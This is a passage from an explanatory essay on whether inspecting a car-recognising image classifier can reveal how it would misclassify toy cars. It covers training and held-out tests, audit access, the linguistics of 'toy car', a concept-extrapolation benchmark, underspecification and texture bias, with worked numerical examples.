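# Whether inspecting a vision model trained to recognise cars can reveal how it would misclassify toys

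## What a car classifier computes and what it means to inspect one

An image classifier is a computer program that gives an image a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "car" and "frog". Its makers collect correctly labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its scores fit the labels, so the makers do not write the rules for telling the labels apart. Most classifiers today are artificial neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic with millions of these adjustable numbers.

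The makers of a classifier have no written rules to check. Their model may label thousands of car photographs correctly and still misclassify an object they never showed it, such as a toy car on a carpet. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes to arrive at its outputs. If they can do this well enough, they might be able to predict the error with the toy before anyone uses the model.

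### From photograph to label

A computer stores a photograph of a car as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford University's computer vision course, point out that all the pixels change when the camera moves, although the object stays the same. This is one reason why programmers have no obvious way to write a rule by hand for recognising a car.

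*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a classifier that researchers have since inspected more closely than almost any other. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers, and passes it through 22 layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it.

Most of these layers are convolutional. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) shows the arithmetic on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A filter is a small grid of adjustable numbers, called weights, that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours. The computer multiplies each of the 75 pixel values in the patch by its weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a single number. That number is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Sliding the filter across the image produces a map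 of 28 by 28 numbers, and negative values become zero. Six filters produce six maps, and the next layer's filters run over those maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of the earlier patterns.

Each intermediate number that the network computes is called a unit or neuron, and the whole map of numbers from one filter is called a channel. A feature is a property of the image that the network computes and uses, such as the presence of a wheel. According to Li and colleagues, filters in the first layer often learn edges at a particular angle or contrasts between colours, while deeper layers tend to learn larger structures such as eyes or letters. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found wheel detectors in the later layers of InceptionV1 and traced how the network combines wheels and windows to detect cars. They also found a single unit that responds to cat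 faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so units and features do not match one to one.

Since about 2021, much of computer vision has switched to another design, the transformer. A transformer classifier combines information from across the image in a different way, but it also turns pixels into layers of internal numbers and ends with a score for each label.

The raw score for a label is its logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function. If z_i is the logit for label i and the list has K labels, the probability of label i is

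p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the list is only "cat", "car" and "frog", and the photograph of the car produces the logits 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, the numbers in the first Stanford lecture. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.13 for "cat", 0.87 for "car" and almost 0 for "frog". The program outputs "car", the label with the highest probability.

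Softmax probabilities always add up to one across the list. The 0.87 therefore means that "car" scored well above "cat" and "frog", and it carries no information about objects that are not on the list. A photograph of a toy car, or of a teapot, would also come out as a cat, a car or a frog. Designers who want to allow for several labels at once, or for none, can apply the sigmoid function to each logit separately:

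σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 5.1 to 0.99 and a logit of −1.7 to 0.15. The values for different classes need not add up to one, and all of them can be low. A classifier with a single output for "car" or "not a car" usually works this way. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers "car" when the logit is above zero.

### Training and the held-out test set

Before training, the weights are random and every label gets roughly the same score. Training reduces the loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The image behind the three logits in the Stanford lecture is actually a cat, so the model was wrong and the loss is −ln(0.13), or 2.04. If the image were a car, as supposed above, the loss would be only 0.14. A network that gives each of 1,000 labels the same probability has a loss of about 6.9. The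 training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight to slightly reduce the average loss over the training images, makes the adjustment, and repeats this many times.

The loss depends only on the scores and the labels, with no term for wheels, engines or the size of a real car. Any feature that lowers the loss is useful to the network, including a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of the label's meaning.

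The best-known collection of training images is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard for image classifiers. It has 1,000 labels, with one correct label per image, and 1,281,167 training images from Flickr and other search engines. Paid online workers voted on whether each image contained a given object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

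Accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to quality because a program could memorise them. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that stores every training image and copies the label of the most similar one, so it is always right on the images it has stored. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and the held-out test set to measure the final version, ideally only once. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its organisers withheld the test labels, so entrants sent their predictions to a server for marking. Those labels are still not public, so many researchers use the validation images as their test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does.

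The same division now exists in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the EU AI Act's definitions, distinguishes training, validation and testing data. It describes testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

The images in a held-out test set come from the same source as the training images. For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the additional images with the same search strategy and divided them at random between validation and test. A model's test score is therefore a good estimate of how it will do on more photographs of that kind. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, that a good score does not imply that the network has learned an adequate solution, since the images in actual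 use may be different.

### Testing, inspection and access

Inspecting a classifier means studying how it computes its answers, whereas testing it means showing it images and counting the errors. Inspection is difficult even for someone who has the model on their own computer. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that the weights are easy to look at and that researchers understand the mathematical operations perfectly well, but can't connect millions of numbers to the concepts that people care about. They compare this with a simple model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. That model has one main number for each input, so anyone can see which input matters more, whereas a single weight in an image classifier has no such plain meaning.

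Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method broadly, as any process that characterises a system's behaviour in terms that humans can understand. Some of these methods don't examine the network's internals. For instance, an inspector can cover the wheels in a photograph and record how far the score for "car" falls. Other methods produce an attribution map, a heat map of how much each part of an image is estimated to contribute to the output. Others try to identify features directly from the network's units.

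Which of these an inspector can use depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system. It includes the weights, the activations (the values of the units for a given image), the gradients (how much an output would change after a small change to a pixel or a weight) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. Casper and colleagues add a category of their own, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developers made the model, including the training data. For a car classifier the differences look like this:

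| What the examiner does | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Scores the model on a held-out test set | Black-box |
| Photographs toy cars, submits the pictures and reads the labels | Black-box |
| Uses gradients to alter an image until the label changes | White-box |
| Works out which features the units compute | White-box |
| Searches the training photographs for toys | Outside-the-box |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a serious audit. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible images, and the choice of images shapes the result. A query can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out without further assumptions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that an auditor needs, and notes that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. If a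 model labels a photograph of a toy as "car", an evaluator can observe this directly, whereas an account of the model's features is an interpretation that may be mistaken. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that an inspector should use what they find inside a network to predict how it will label images, then test that prediction.

### Two questions about toys

Someone about to use a car classifier might ask what it will do with toy cars. Misclassifying them is then a suspected failure, because the person already has that possible error in mind. If the person asks instead which objects the model will get wrong, the answer could be toy cars, or it could be an unsuspected failure, which is one that nobody has thought to look for.

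Someone can easily get a partial answer about toy cars without access to the model's internals, by photographing fifty toy cars, running the pictures through the model and reading the labels. Inspection would have to add something to this, such as the reason the model gave those labels or grounds for expecting the same result with other toys.

Nobody knows which photographs to take to answer the open question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A tester who thought to check for this could have done so in an afternoon, but the idea is not obvious.

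Sharkey and colleagues divide the methods for looking inside networks into two groups. In what they call concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a concept, such as "toy" or "shiny plastic", and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. This is useful when the researcher already suspects a particular failure. In reverse engineering, the researcher starts with the network, breaks it into components, forms a hypothesis about what each component does, and tests it. Since this does not require a list of concepts in advance, it could in principle reveal a feature that nobody expected.

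Four conditions must hold if inspection is to reveal how a car classifier would misclassify toys:

1. There is a right answer for the toy. If people cannot settle whether "car" is the correct label for a toy car, no study of the network can establish that the label is an error.
2. The inspector can read the model's features accurately. Räuker and colleagues ask for "verification, not persuasion", meaning that an explanation should match the computation and not merely look plausible.
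3. The reading predicts what the model does with images that it has not yet processed. Sharkey and colleagues build this into their definition of understanding a network, which is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve some other practical goal.
4. The relevant feature comes to light even if nobody suspected it.

Someone who asks only about toy cars doesn't need the last condition, because they already suspect that the model might misclassify toys. They would need all four conditions to find out what else might go wrong.

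## Whether calling a toy car a car is a mistake

Whether it is a mistake to label a toy car "car" depends on what the label is for. A self-driving car has to react to real vehicles, so its driving system should not label a toy car in a shop window "car" and brake. A program that sorts a toy museum's photographs into cars, trains, dolls and animals should label the same toy "car", because the curators will look for it under that label.

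A classifier produces a false positive when it answers "car" for something that is not a car, and a false negative when it fails to answer "car" for something that is. Which answers are errors therefore depends on what counts as a car. For the driving system, only real cars count, so answering "car" for the model car in the window is a false positive, and missing a real car is a false negative. For the museum, "car" means a toy in the shape of a car, so a toy car placed among the trains is a false negative, and a toy tractor placed among the cars is a false positive.

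Missing a real car is also more dangerous than mistaking a toy for one. It can kill someone, while braking for a toy in a shop window mostly endangers whoever is driving behind. Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold above which the model's sigmoid output counts as "car". If they lower it from 0.5 to 0.2, the model will miss fewer real cars but label more toys as cars. A developer might therefore knowingly accept some false positives on toys, although they would still be errors.

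### How the makers of datasets settled it

Many developers never write their own standard for what counts as a car. They train on images that other people labelled, so they adopt whatever those people meant by "car".

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* explains that ImageNet's organisers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Open English Wordnet defines a car as "a motor vehicle with four wheels", usually with an internal combustion engine. ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels includes ten kinds of car (ambulance, beach wagon, cab, convertible, jeep, limousine, minivan, Model T, racer and sports car) but no plain "car". HyperDic's *car* defines each of the ten. A sports car, for example, is small and low with a high-powered engine, and a cab is a car whose driver takes passengers for money. By these definitions a die-cast toy is not a car,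 since it has no engine and nobody drives it.

The people who checked ImageNet's images saw only photographs, however, so they could not check for an engine. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that their instructions asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." That wording rules out a drawing of a car but not a photograph of a toy car. ImageNet certainly contains some likenesses. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that there are many under the label "triceratops", as one would expect for an animal that nobody can photograph alive.

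The organisers of the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, an annual competition that began in 2005, wrote a rule about toys. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes the task as reporting whether a photograph contained any of 20 kinds of object, including cars. Hays reproduces the 2011 guidelines for annotators in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a lecture on computer vision. Annotators had to label toys "that look just like real cars", but not "cartoony" ones. They also had to label objects in posters and pictures if they were photorealistic. Go-carts, tractors, lorries and emergency vehicles did not count as cars.

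This standard is based on appearance, so a well-proportioned model of a Ferrari counts as a car, while a go-cart that someone can drive does not. A driving system trained on these labels would give the intended answer by calling the model in the shop window a car. It would score well on a held-out test set with the same labels but still be unsuitable for use on the road.

Annotators for Google's Open Images collection drew boxes around objects from 600 categories and marked whether each object was a depiction. Open Images' *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships* describes a depiction as something like a cartoon or drawing, "not a real physical instance". The attribute, IsDepiction, is 1 for a depiction, 0 for a real object and −1 for unknown, so a drawing of a car is labelled "car" but also has the value 1. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018)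 reports the mark on 5.45% of the training boxes, about 800,000 of 14.6 million. The developer of a driving system can discard those boxes while the museum keeps them.

Neither document mentions toys, so it is less clear what an annotator should do with one. *The Open Images Dataset V4* counts statues as depictions, and its example shows two busts that annotators marked as depictions of people. A toy car is also a solid likeness, so by analogy it should get a 1. But an annotator who had read only about cartoons and drawings could reasonably decide that a toy is a real physical object and enter 0.

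Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach to ImageNet's when they built ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions). They searched mainly on Flickr for ImageNet's objects together with words such as "toy", "origami", "plush object" and "tattoo". Paid workers and then graduate students filtered the results, leaving 30,000 images. Each image keeps the object's ordinary label, so the correct label for a toy jeep is "jeep".

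ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and few of them are cars. They include jeep and ambulance, two of ImageNet's ten kinds of car, though an ambulance would not count as a car under the PASCAL guidelines. They also include pickup truck, school bus, fire engine and tractor, but not sports car, cab, convertible, minivan or limousine. Hendrycks and colleagues chose labels for which renditions were easy to find and mistakes would be egregious. The dataset provides good evidence about toys in general but little about toy cars. Classifiers have high error rates on it, but failing to call a toy jeep a jeep is an error only if that is what it ought to be called.

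### Whether "toy car" works like "fake gun" or like "red car"

One could try to settle these disagreements by looking at ordinary English. A red car is a car, but most people would say that a fake gun is not a gun. If "toy" works like "fake", then calling a toy car a car is false, whatever the label is used for.

Linguists have a standard classification of adjectives for this purpose, which Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, reviewed. Write ‖car‖ for the set of all things that the noun "car" applies to. The classes are:

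- **Intersective:** ‖red car‖ = ‖red‖ ∩ ‖car‖. A red car is red and is a car.
- **Subsective:** ‖skilful surgeon‖ ⊆ ‖surgeon‖. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but if she also plays the violin she may not be a skilful violinist.
- **Privative:** ‖fake gun‖ ∩ ‖gun‖ = ∅. Nothing is both a fake gun and a gun.
- **Plain non-subsective:** an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer, so nothing follows either way.

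*Fake Guns and Stone Lions* (Coulson and Fauconnier, 1999) gives Hans Kamp's original 1975 definition, under which an adjective A is privative if "No AN is a N" is true for the noun N. On this view, no toy car is a car.

Barbara Partee came to doubt that any adjective is privative. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, lists "toy" beside "fake" as a case that has always been troubling. "A fake gun is not a gun" sounds true, but people also ask "Is that gun real or fake?" If the word "gun" excluded fakes, the question would make no sense, and "real gun" would always be redundant. The same argument applies to asking whether the car in a photograph is real or a toy.

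Her explanation uses two principles from her earlier paper with Kamp. The Head Primacy Principle is that listeners interpret the noun first and then fit the adjective to it. The Non-Vacuity Principle is that they try to interpret any description so that it applies to some things and not to others. With "sharp knife" the two work together: knives are generally sharp, so listeners take the phrase to mean one that is sharp for a knife. With "toy car" they conflict. Someone who starts with motor vehicles and then looks for the toys among them finds none. Partee proposes that non-vacuity wins in such cases, and the noun stretches until the phrase applies to something:

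‖car‖ (stretched) = ‖car‖ ∪ ‖toy car‖

If "car" covers toy cars as well as real ones, "toy" is an ordinary subsective adjective, one that picks out some of the things the noun covers. Partee points to "stone lion" and "rubber duck", where people hardly notice the shift from an animal to a likeness of one. She also cites Anita Nowak's finding that Polish speakers can move "large", "skilful", "counterfeit" and "fictitious" to the opposite end of the sentence from their noun, but not "alleged" or "potential". The supposedly privative adjectives, "counterfeit" and "fictitious", therefore behave like the ordinary ones, which is odd if privative adjectives are the most extreme exceptions.

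Not everyone agrees. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, argues that "fake" does negate its noun, and that a fake P is something intended to resemble a P that is not a P. Four borderline objects show how much depends on this dispute for a classifier:

| Object | "Car" keeps its dictionary meaning | "Car" stretches to fit the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered ride-on car for a child | Car | Car |
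| Drivable miniature with an engine | Car | Car |
| Full-size clay model in a design studio | Not a car | Car, to the designers |
| Photograph of a car on a poster | Not a car | Car, to someone pointing at the poster |

The ride-on car is a problem for the privative view. Most people would call it a toy car, so on that view it is not a car, yet it has a motor and four wheels and meets the dictionary definition. With the drivable miniature, "toy" could just mean "small", as in "toy poodle", which is one of ImageNet-R's 200 labels and refers to a real dog. Partee's view accommodates both objects. If there is a child on the ride-on car, the label hardly matters for the driving system, because the system has to stop anyway.

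The clay model is the reverse case. It has no engine and will never move, so calling it a car is an error under the dictionary meaning. But if the designers have painted it well, a photograph of it may be indistinguishable from one of a finished car. In that case, no classifier that works from pixels alone could avoid the error, and inspecting the network would not reveal a fault that a better network could correct.

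The poster shows how much image classifiers already rely on nouns stretched to cover pictures of things. Partee remarks that parents point at a picture book and say "There's the doggy!", and that psychologists who test people's concepts with pictures write as if they had used the objects themselves. Every input to a classifier is a picture, and its label names what the picture shows. "Car" is a mistake for the poster only if we also require that a real car stood in front of the camera.

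If Partee is right, both answers about toy cars sound acceptable because whether "car" includes toys depends on the conversation. Without a word like "toy" or "fake", people usually assume the real thing. In her example, nobody would count fake guns under a law limiting how many guns a person may own. A classifier's label doesn't appear in a sentence, so the context has to come from the intended use or from written rules like PASCAL's. Guerrini's view gives a firmer answer about the English word, but it would not make the museum's program wrong, since the curators can define their label as they like.

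### Asking which meaning was intended

Written rules only cover the ambiguities their authors foresaw. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who co-founded the company Aligned AI, has proposed that the system itself should find the others. He calls this skill concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept learned in a narrow situation to a wider one. Under his proposal, when the training images fit two meanings of a label, the system should form both and have a person choose the intended one.

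*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a test built by Aligned AI in which each image is a face with a word written on it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the labels fit a rule about expressions and a rule about text equally well. The classifier is then shown an unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY". Neither answer is right until someone specifies whether they wanted to detect emotions or read words.

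The system also receives unlabelled images, and in some of these the face and the word conflict. The share of conflicting images is called the mix rate. The system has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, and Aligned AI scores them on images with equal numbers of the four combinations. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would average 0.75, because they would always be right about the words and right half the time about the expressions, so only scores above 0.75 are meaningful. Aligned AI's own method reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. An earlier algorithm, DivDis, tends to work best at around 50%, where the word gives no clue to the expression.

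In the case of cars, the labelled photographs might all show real cars, which fit both "vehicle that carries people" and "object shaped like a car". If the unlabelled photographs included some toys, the system could learn the two meanings separately, pick a toy on which they disagree, and ask about it. The answer would apply to other toys too, unlike the answer given to a system that detects an unfamiliar image and asks only for its label. The approach needs some toys among the unlabelled photographs, though Aligned AI eventually wants a method that can work from a single image, or even a hypothetical one.

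In the comments on the post, someone asked how to stop entrants from cropping each image so that one classifier received only the word and the other only the face. The reply was to ask them not to cheat, since cropping would use their own knowledge of what the features were. A commenter named Koen agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that if he were buying a safety product, he would prefer it to contain such knowledge. Using engineers' knowledge of the problem is a normal part of safety engineering. Aligned AI replied that companies should employ engineers who know the domain, and that it intended the benchmark as a simplified model of automatically detecting unexpected ambiguities once a system is in use, to help those engineers. Koen accepted this.

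The objection seems right for toy cars. PASCAL's organisers dealt with them in one line of their guidelines, and the developer of a driving system could do the same before collecting any images. Armstrong's proposal would be more valuable for ambiguities that nobody had listed, but HappyFaces provides little evidence about those, because its designers included one ambiguity with two interpretations and told entrants to return two classifiers. Photographs of cars also fit "shiny object with wheels", "thing on tarmac" and many other rules, and a system that formed all of them would have to decide which disagreements between them were worth asking a person about.

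## Why good test scores do not settle what happens with a toy car

Two classifiers can assign the same label to every image in a held-out test set and still label a toy car differently. This can happen even with models so small that a person can check their arithmetic by hand.

### Two models with the same test score

Suppose a classifier has to decide between "car" and "not a car" using only three features: wheels, windows and road. Each feature is 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if not. Two possible models have these logits:

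- Model A: 3 · wheels + 2 · windows + 4 · road − 6
- Model B: 4.5 · wheels + 4.5 · windows − 6

Both use the sigmoid function with a threshold of 0.5. Each training photograph shows either a car on a road, where all three features are 1, or a scene such as a kitchen, where all three are 0. So only the first two rows of the table occur in training.

| Photograph | Wheels | Windows | Road | Model A | Model B |
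|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Toy car on a carpet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Toy car on a play mat printed with a road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Real car on a lawn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Both models output a logit of 3 for the car on a road and −6 for the kitchen, so their losses are equal on every training photograph. The held-out test set contains the same two kinds of photograph, so both models also get a perfect score on it, and making it ten times larger would not distinguish them.

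The toy on the carpet has wheels and windows but no road. Model A's logit is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, a probability of 0.27, so it classifies the toy as "not a car". Model B's logit is still 3, so it classifies the toy as a car. On the play mat, the printed road adds back 4 to Model A's logit, raising it to 3, and Model A also classifies the toy as a car.

Whether or not a toy should count as a car, neither model has a feature that distinguishes toys from real cars. Model A's score of 0.27 for the toy on the carpet would suit the developer of a driving system, but only by luck, because a real car on a lawn gets the same score.

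Model A has a weight of 4 on the road and Model B has none, so anyone who inspects the weights can tell the models apart and predict the third row of the table without a photograph of a toy. Any three weights that add up to 9, with the same constant of −6, fit the training photographs equally well. If r is the weight on the road, the logit for a toy on a carpet is (9 − r) − 6, or 3 − r. The model classifies the toy as "car" if r is below 3 and "not a car" if r is above 3, but the training photographs don't determine r.

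The random starting weights then determine the value of r. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and in these photographs the three features always have the same value. All three weights therefore receive the same adjustment at every step, so the initial differences between them remain at the end. Model A could have started with weights of 0, −1 and 1, and Model B with 1.5, 1.5 and −3, with training adding 3 to each weight in both models.

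Real training images are less uniform than this. A few photographs of cars on lawns would push the weights towards Model B, and ImageNet probably has plenty. But a network with millions of weights can use many other combinations of features that always appear together in the images. A real network also has no weight labelled "road", so it is much harder to interpret than Model A.

### Underspecification in trained networks

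D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out images from the same source as the training images. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The example above has two equations, one for each kind of photograph, and four unknowns (the three weights and the constant).

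To find out whether models with similar test scores can behave differently on other images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All of them labelled close to 75.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Their average accuracy was only 25.9% on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions and shares 113 labels with ImageNet. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs with the shared labels and 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs.

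Some of that increase is unsurprising, since models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. The copies' overall accuracy on ObjectNet also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the copies varied more than they would if errors fell at random among them. The copies did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203). The variation was clearer on heavily pixelated images, where average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, around twenty times as large as on the ordinary images.

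Larger models trained on more data had the same problem to a lesser degree. D'Amour and colleagues took a model that Google had pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection and finished training it on ImageNet 30 separate times. The resulting versions reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but pairs of them disagreed on 9.4% of the ImageNet photographs whose labels also appear in ObjectNet, and on 25.3% of the ObjectNet photographs.

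D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut is the best way to predict the training labels. Their example of such a shortcut comes from a network for diagnosing skin cancer, which relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Something similar would happen with cars if, in the training photographs, parked vehicles often hid the wheels while the road was always visible.

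If a shortcut is the best predictor, every well-trained copy of the model should use it, and an inspector might find it by studying the training images alone. If the pipeline is underspecified, copies with the same test score may rely on different features and treat a toy on a carpet differently. The training images then show only what a model might rely on, so the inspector has to examine the particular copy that people will use.

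Researchers disagree about whether a model with a better test score is more likely to do well on other kinds of images. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested 25 models on AI-generated pictures of objects and found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also did better on these pictures. All of them still lost more than 16 points, and some lost 50 to 60. *PUG* (2023), which used computer-rendered objects, found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness to changes such as rotation. One of its models beat another on ImageNet but did worse under every change tested. A test score may therefore be of some help in comparing many models on average, but it is a poor guide to how one model will respond to a particular change.

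### How a toy differs from a car in a photograph

A good test score can fail to carry over to new photographs even when the cars are real. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild* (2017) used over a million images covering 2,657 categories of car. A model trained on photographs from sales websites correctly identified the category in 73.9% of other photographs from those sites, but its performance dropped "catastrophically" on cars in Google Street View.

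A photograph of a toy car can differ from one of a real car in several ways at once. The background may be a carpet, a hand may be in the picture, and the photo may be taken from above at an unusual angle. The toy may be plastic with oversized wheels, and the picture may give no indication of its size. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these differences separately, though usually with other objects.

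#### Background and hands

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked through tens of thousands of misclassified photographs and noticed that models associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks. They attribute this to each label applying to the whole image during training, so that whatever often appears around an object can become associated with its label. These observations came from looking at the mistakes and do not measure how often backgrounds cause them.

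*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested this more systematically by cropping ObjectNet photographs to a box around the object, which removes most of the background. It then added distortions to 1,130 images and ran three classifiers on them. For nearly all of the 113 categories, the classifiers did better on the cropped images than on the full ones. Cropping also makes the object fill more of the network's input, so removing the background may not explain the whole improvement.

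There is also evidence that a classifier can recognise objects without their usual background. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) rendered 30 objects on a plain white background from angles common in ImageNet. Inception-v3, a later version of the GoogLeNet design, labelled 83.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For those objects at least, the network behaved more like Model B than Model A.

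A hand could lower the score for "car", since few photographs of real cars show a hand around the bodywork. It could also raise the score for another label, as anglers' fingers did for fish. No experiment described here isolates the effect of a hand on the score for a toy car.

#### Viewpoint

People mostly photograph cars from the side or front, at standing height and the right way up, but a child can hold a toy car at any angle. *PUG* measured the effect of rotation by turning rendered objects about three axes. One model it tested, a version of CLIP trained to match 400 million images with their captions, scored 72.8% on ImageNet photographs. On the rendered objects, it scored 51.8% when they turned from side to side, 29.0% when they tipped forwards or backwards, and 26.4% when they rolled over. Rendering may account for part of the drop from 72.8%, but it cannot explain why the model did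 so much worse when objects rolled than when they turned, since all the images were rendered in the same way.

*What Inception Net Doesn't See*, a post by abidlabs, reports a similar result from an informal test in which Inception did not recognise upside-down cars at all. The post gives examples but no error rate.

#### Material and proportions

A plastic or die-cast car has a different surface from a real one, which would matter a great deal to a network that relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2019 that many networks do. They replaced the textures in ImageNet images while keeping the shapes, and found that classifiers made too little use of shape. Hendrycks and colleagues later got a result consistent with this when they added training images repainted in the styles of artworks, which made the original texture an unreliable clue. ResNet-50's error fell from 63.9% to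 58.5% on ImageNet-R, a collection of toys, paintings and other renditions, and rose from 7.9% to 8.9% on ordinary photographs with the same labels.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). An image with the shape of one object and the texture of another forces the network to choose between them, and choosing texture there does not show that the network relies on it in normal images. They removed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much performance dropped. They found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape (the shapes of small parts), and that newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence considerably.

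The two views imply different results for a toy. If the network depends on texture, a matt plastic body could lower the score for "car". If it depends on local shape, a toy with convincing wheels and windows could score highly regardless of its material or overall proportions. Burgert and colleagues' method seems to give better evidence about ordinary images because it does not set one feature against another. But their result is a general tendency, so it does not establish what a particular network does.

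A further experiment suggests that overall proportions may matter little on ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers with no information about how the regions of an image are arranged can score competitively on its test set. Such a classifier could detect a wheel and a window without checking that the wheel is the right size for the car, so it would accept a fat little toy with a wheel half its height.

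#### Size

A photograph does not record size directly. A car 4.3 metres long, seen from 8.6 metres away, takes up the same angle in the picture as a 1:43 model 10 centimetres long seen from 20 centimetres away. The lens may blur the carpet behind the model more, and a hand or a skirting board would reveal its size, but a picture of an accurate model against a plain background may contain almost nothing that shows its scale. None of the experiments above tested this with toy cars. Size is the difference between toy and real cars that is most relevant to a driving system, and training only on real cars would not have required a network to learn it.

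#### Small groups of pixels

All these comparisons assume, perhaps wrongly, that networks rely on features that mean something to people. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes work by Brandon Carter, Siddhartha Jain, Jonas Mueller and David Gifford. They repeatedly covered parts of an image until they had the smallest piece on which the classifier was still confident. People could make no sense of these pieces. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, gave confident answers with 95% of the image missing, which leaves about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. Models trained on ImageNet could be over 90% confident using mainly the borders of the image.

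Carter and his colleagues call this overinterpretation. The leftover pixels do predict the label in these datasets, including in their test images, so measuring accuracy on the test images cannot reveal the problem. A photograph of a toy might lack the relevant pixels, or happen to contain them in the carpet. But an image that is 95% blank is unlike anything in the training set, so a confident answer on it does not prove that the model relies on those pixels when given the whole picture.

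### What networks do with toys

The experiments so far suggest reasons why a classifier might or might not label a toy car as a car. There is less direct evidence about toys, and much of it comes from networks trained on data that included toys.

*The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes Toybox, a collection of videos showing 360 objects in 12 categories, including cars. People wearing glasses with built-in cameras filmed the objects while turning and moving them by hand. Real giraffes and helicopters could not be handled this way, so the animals and vehicles are all scale models or "cartoony" toys. The cups, mugs, spoons and balls are ordinary household objects.

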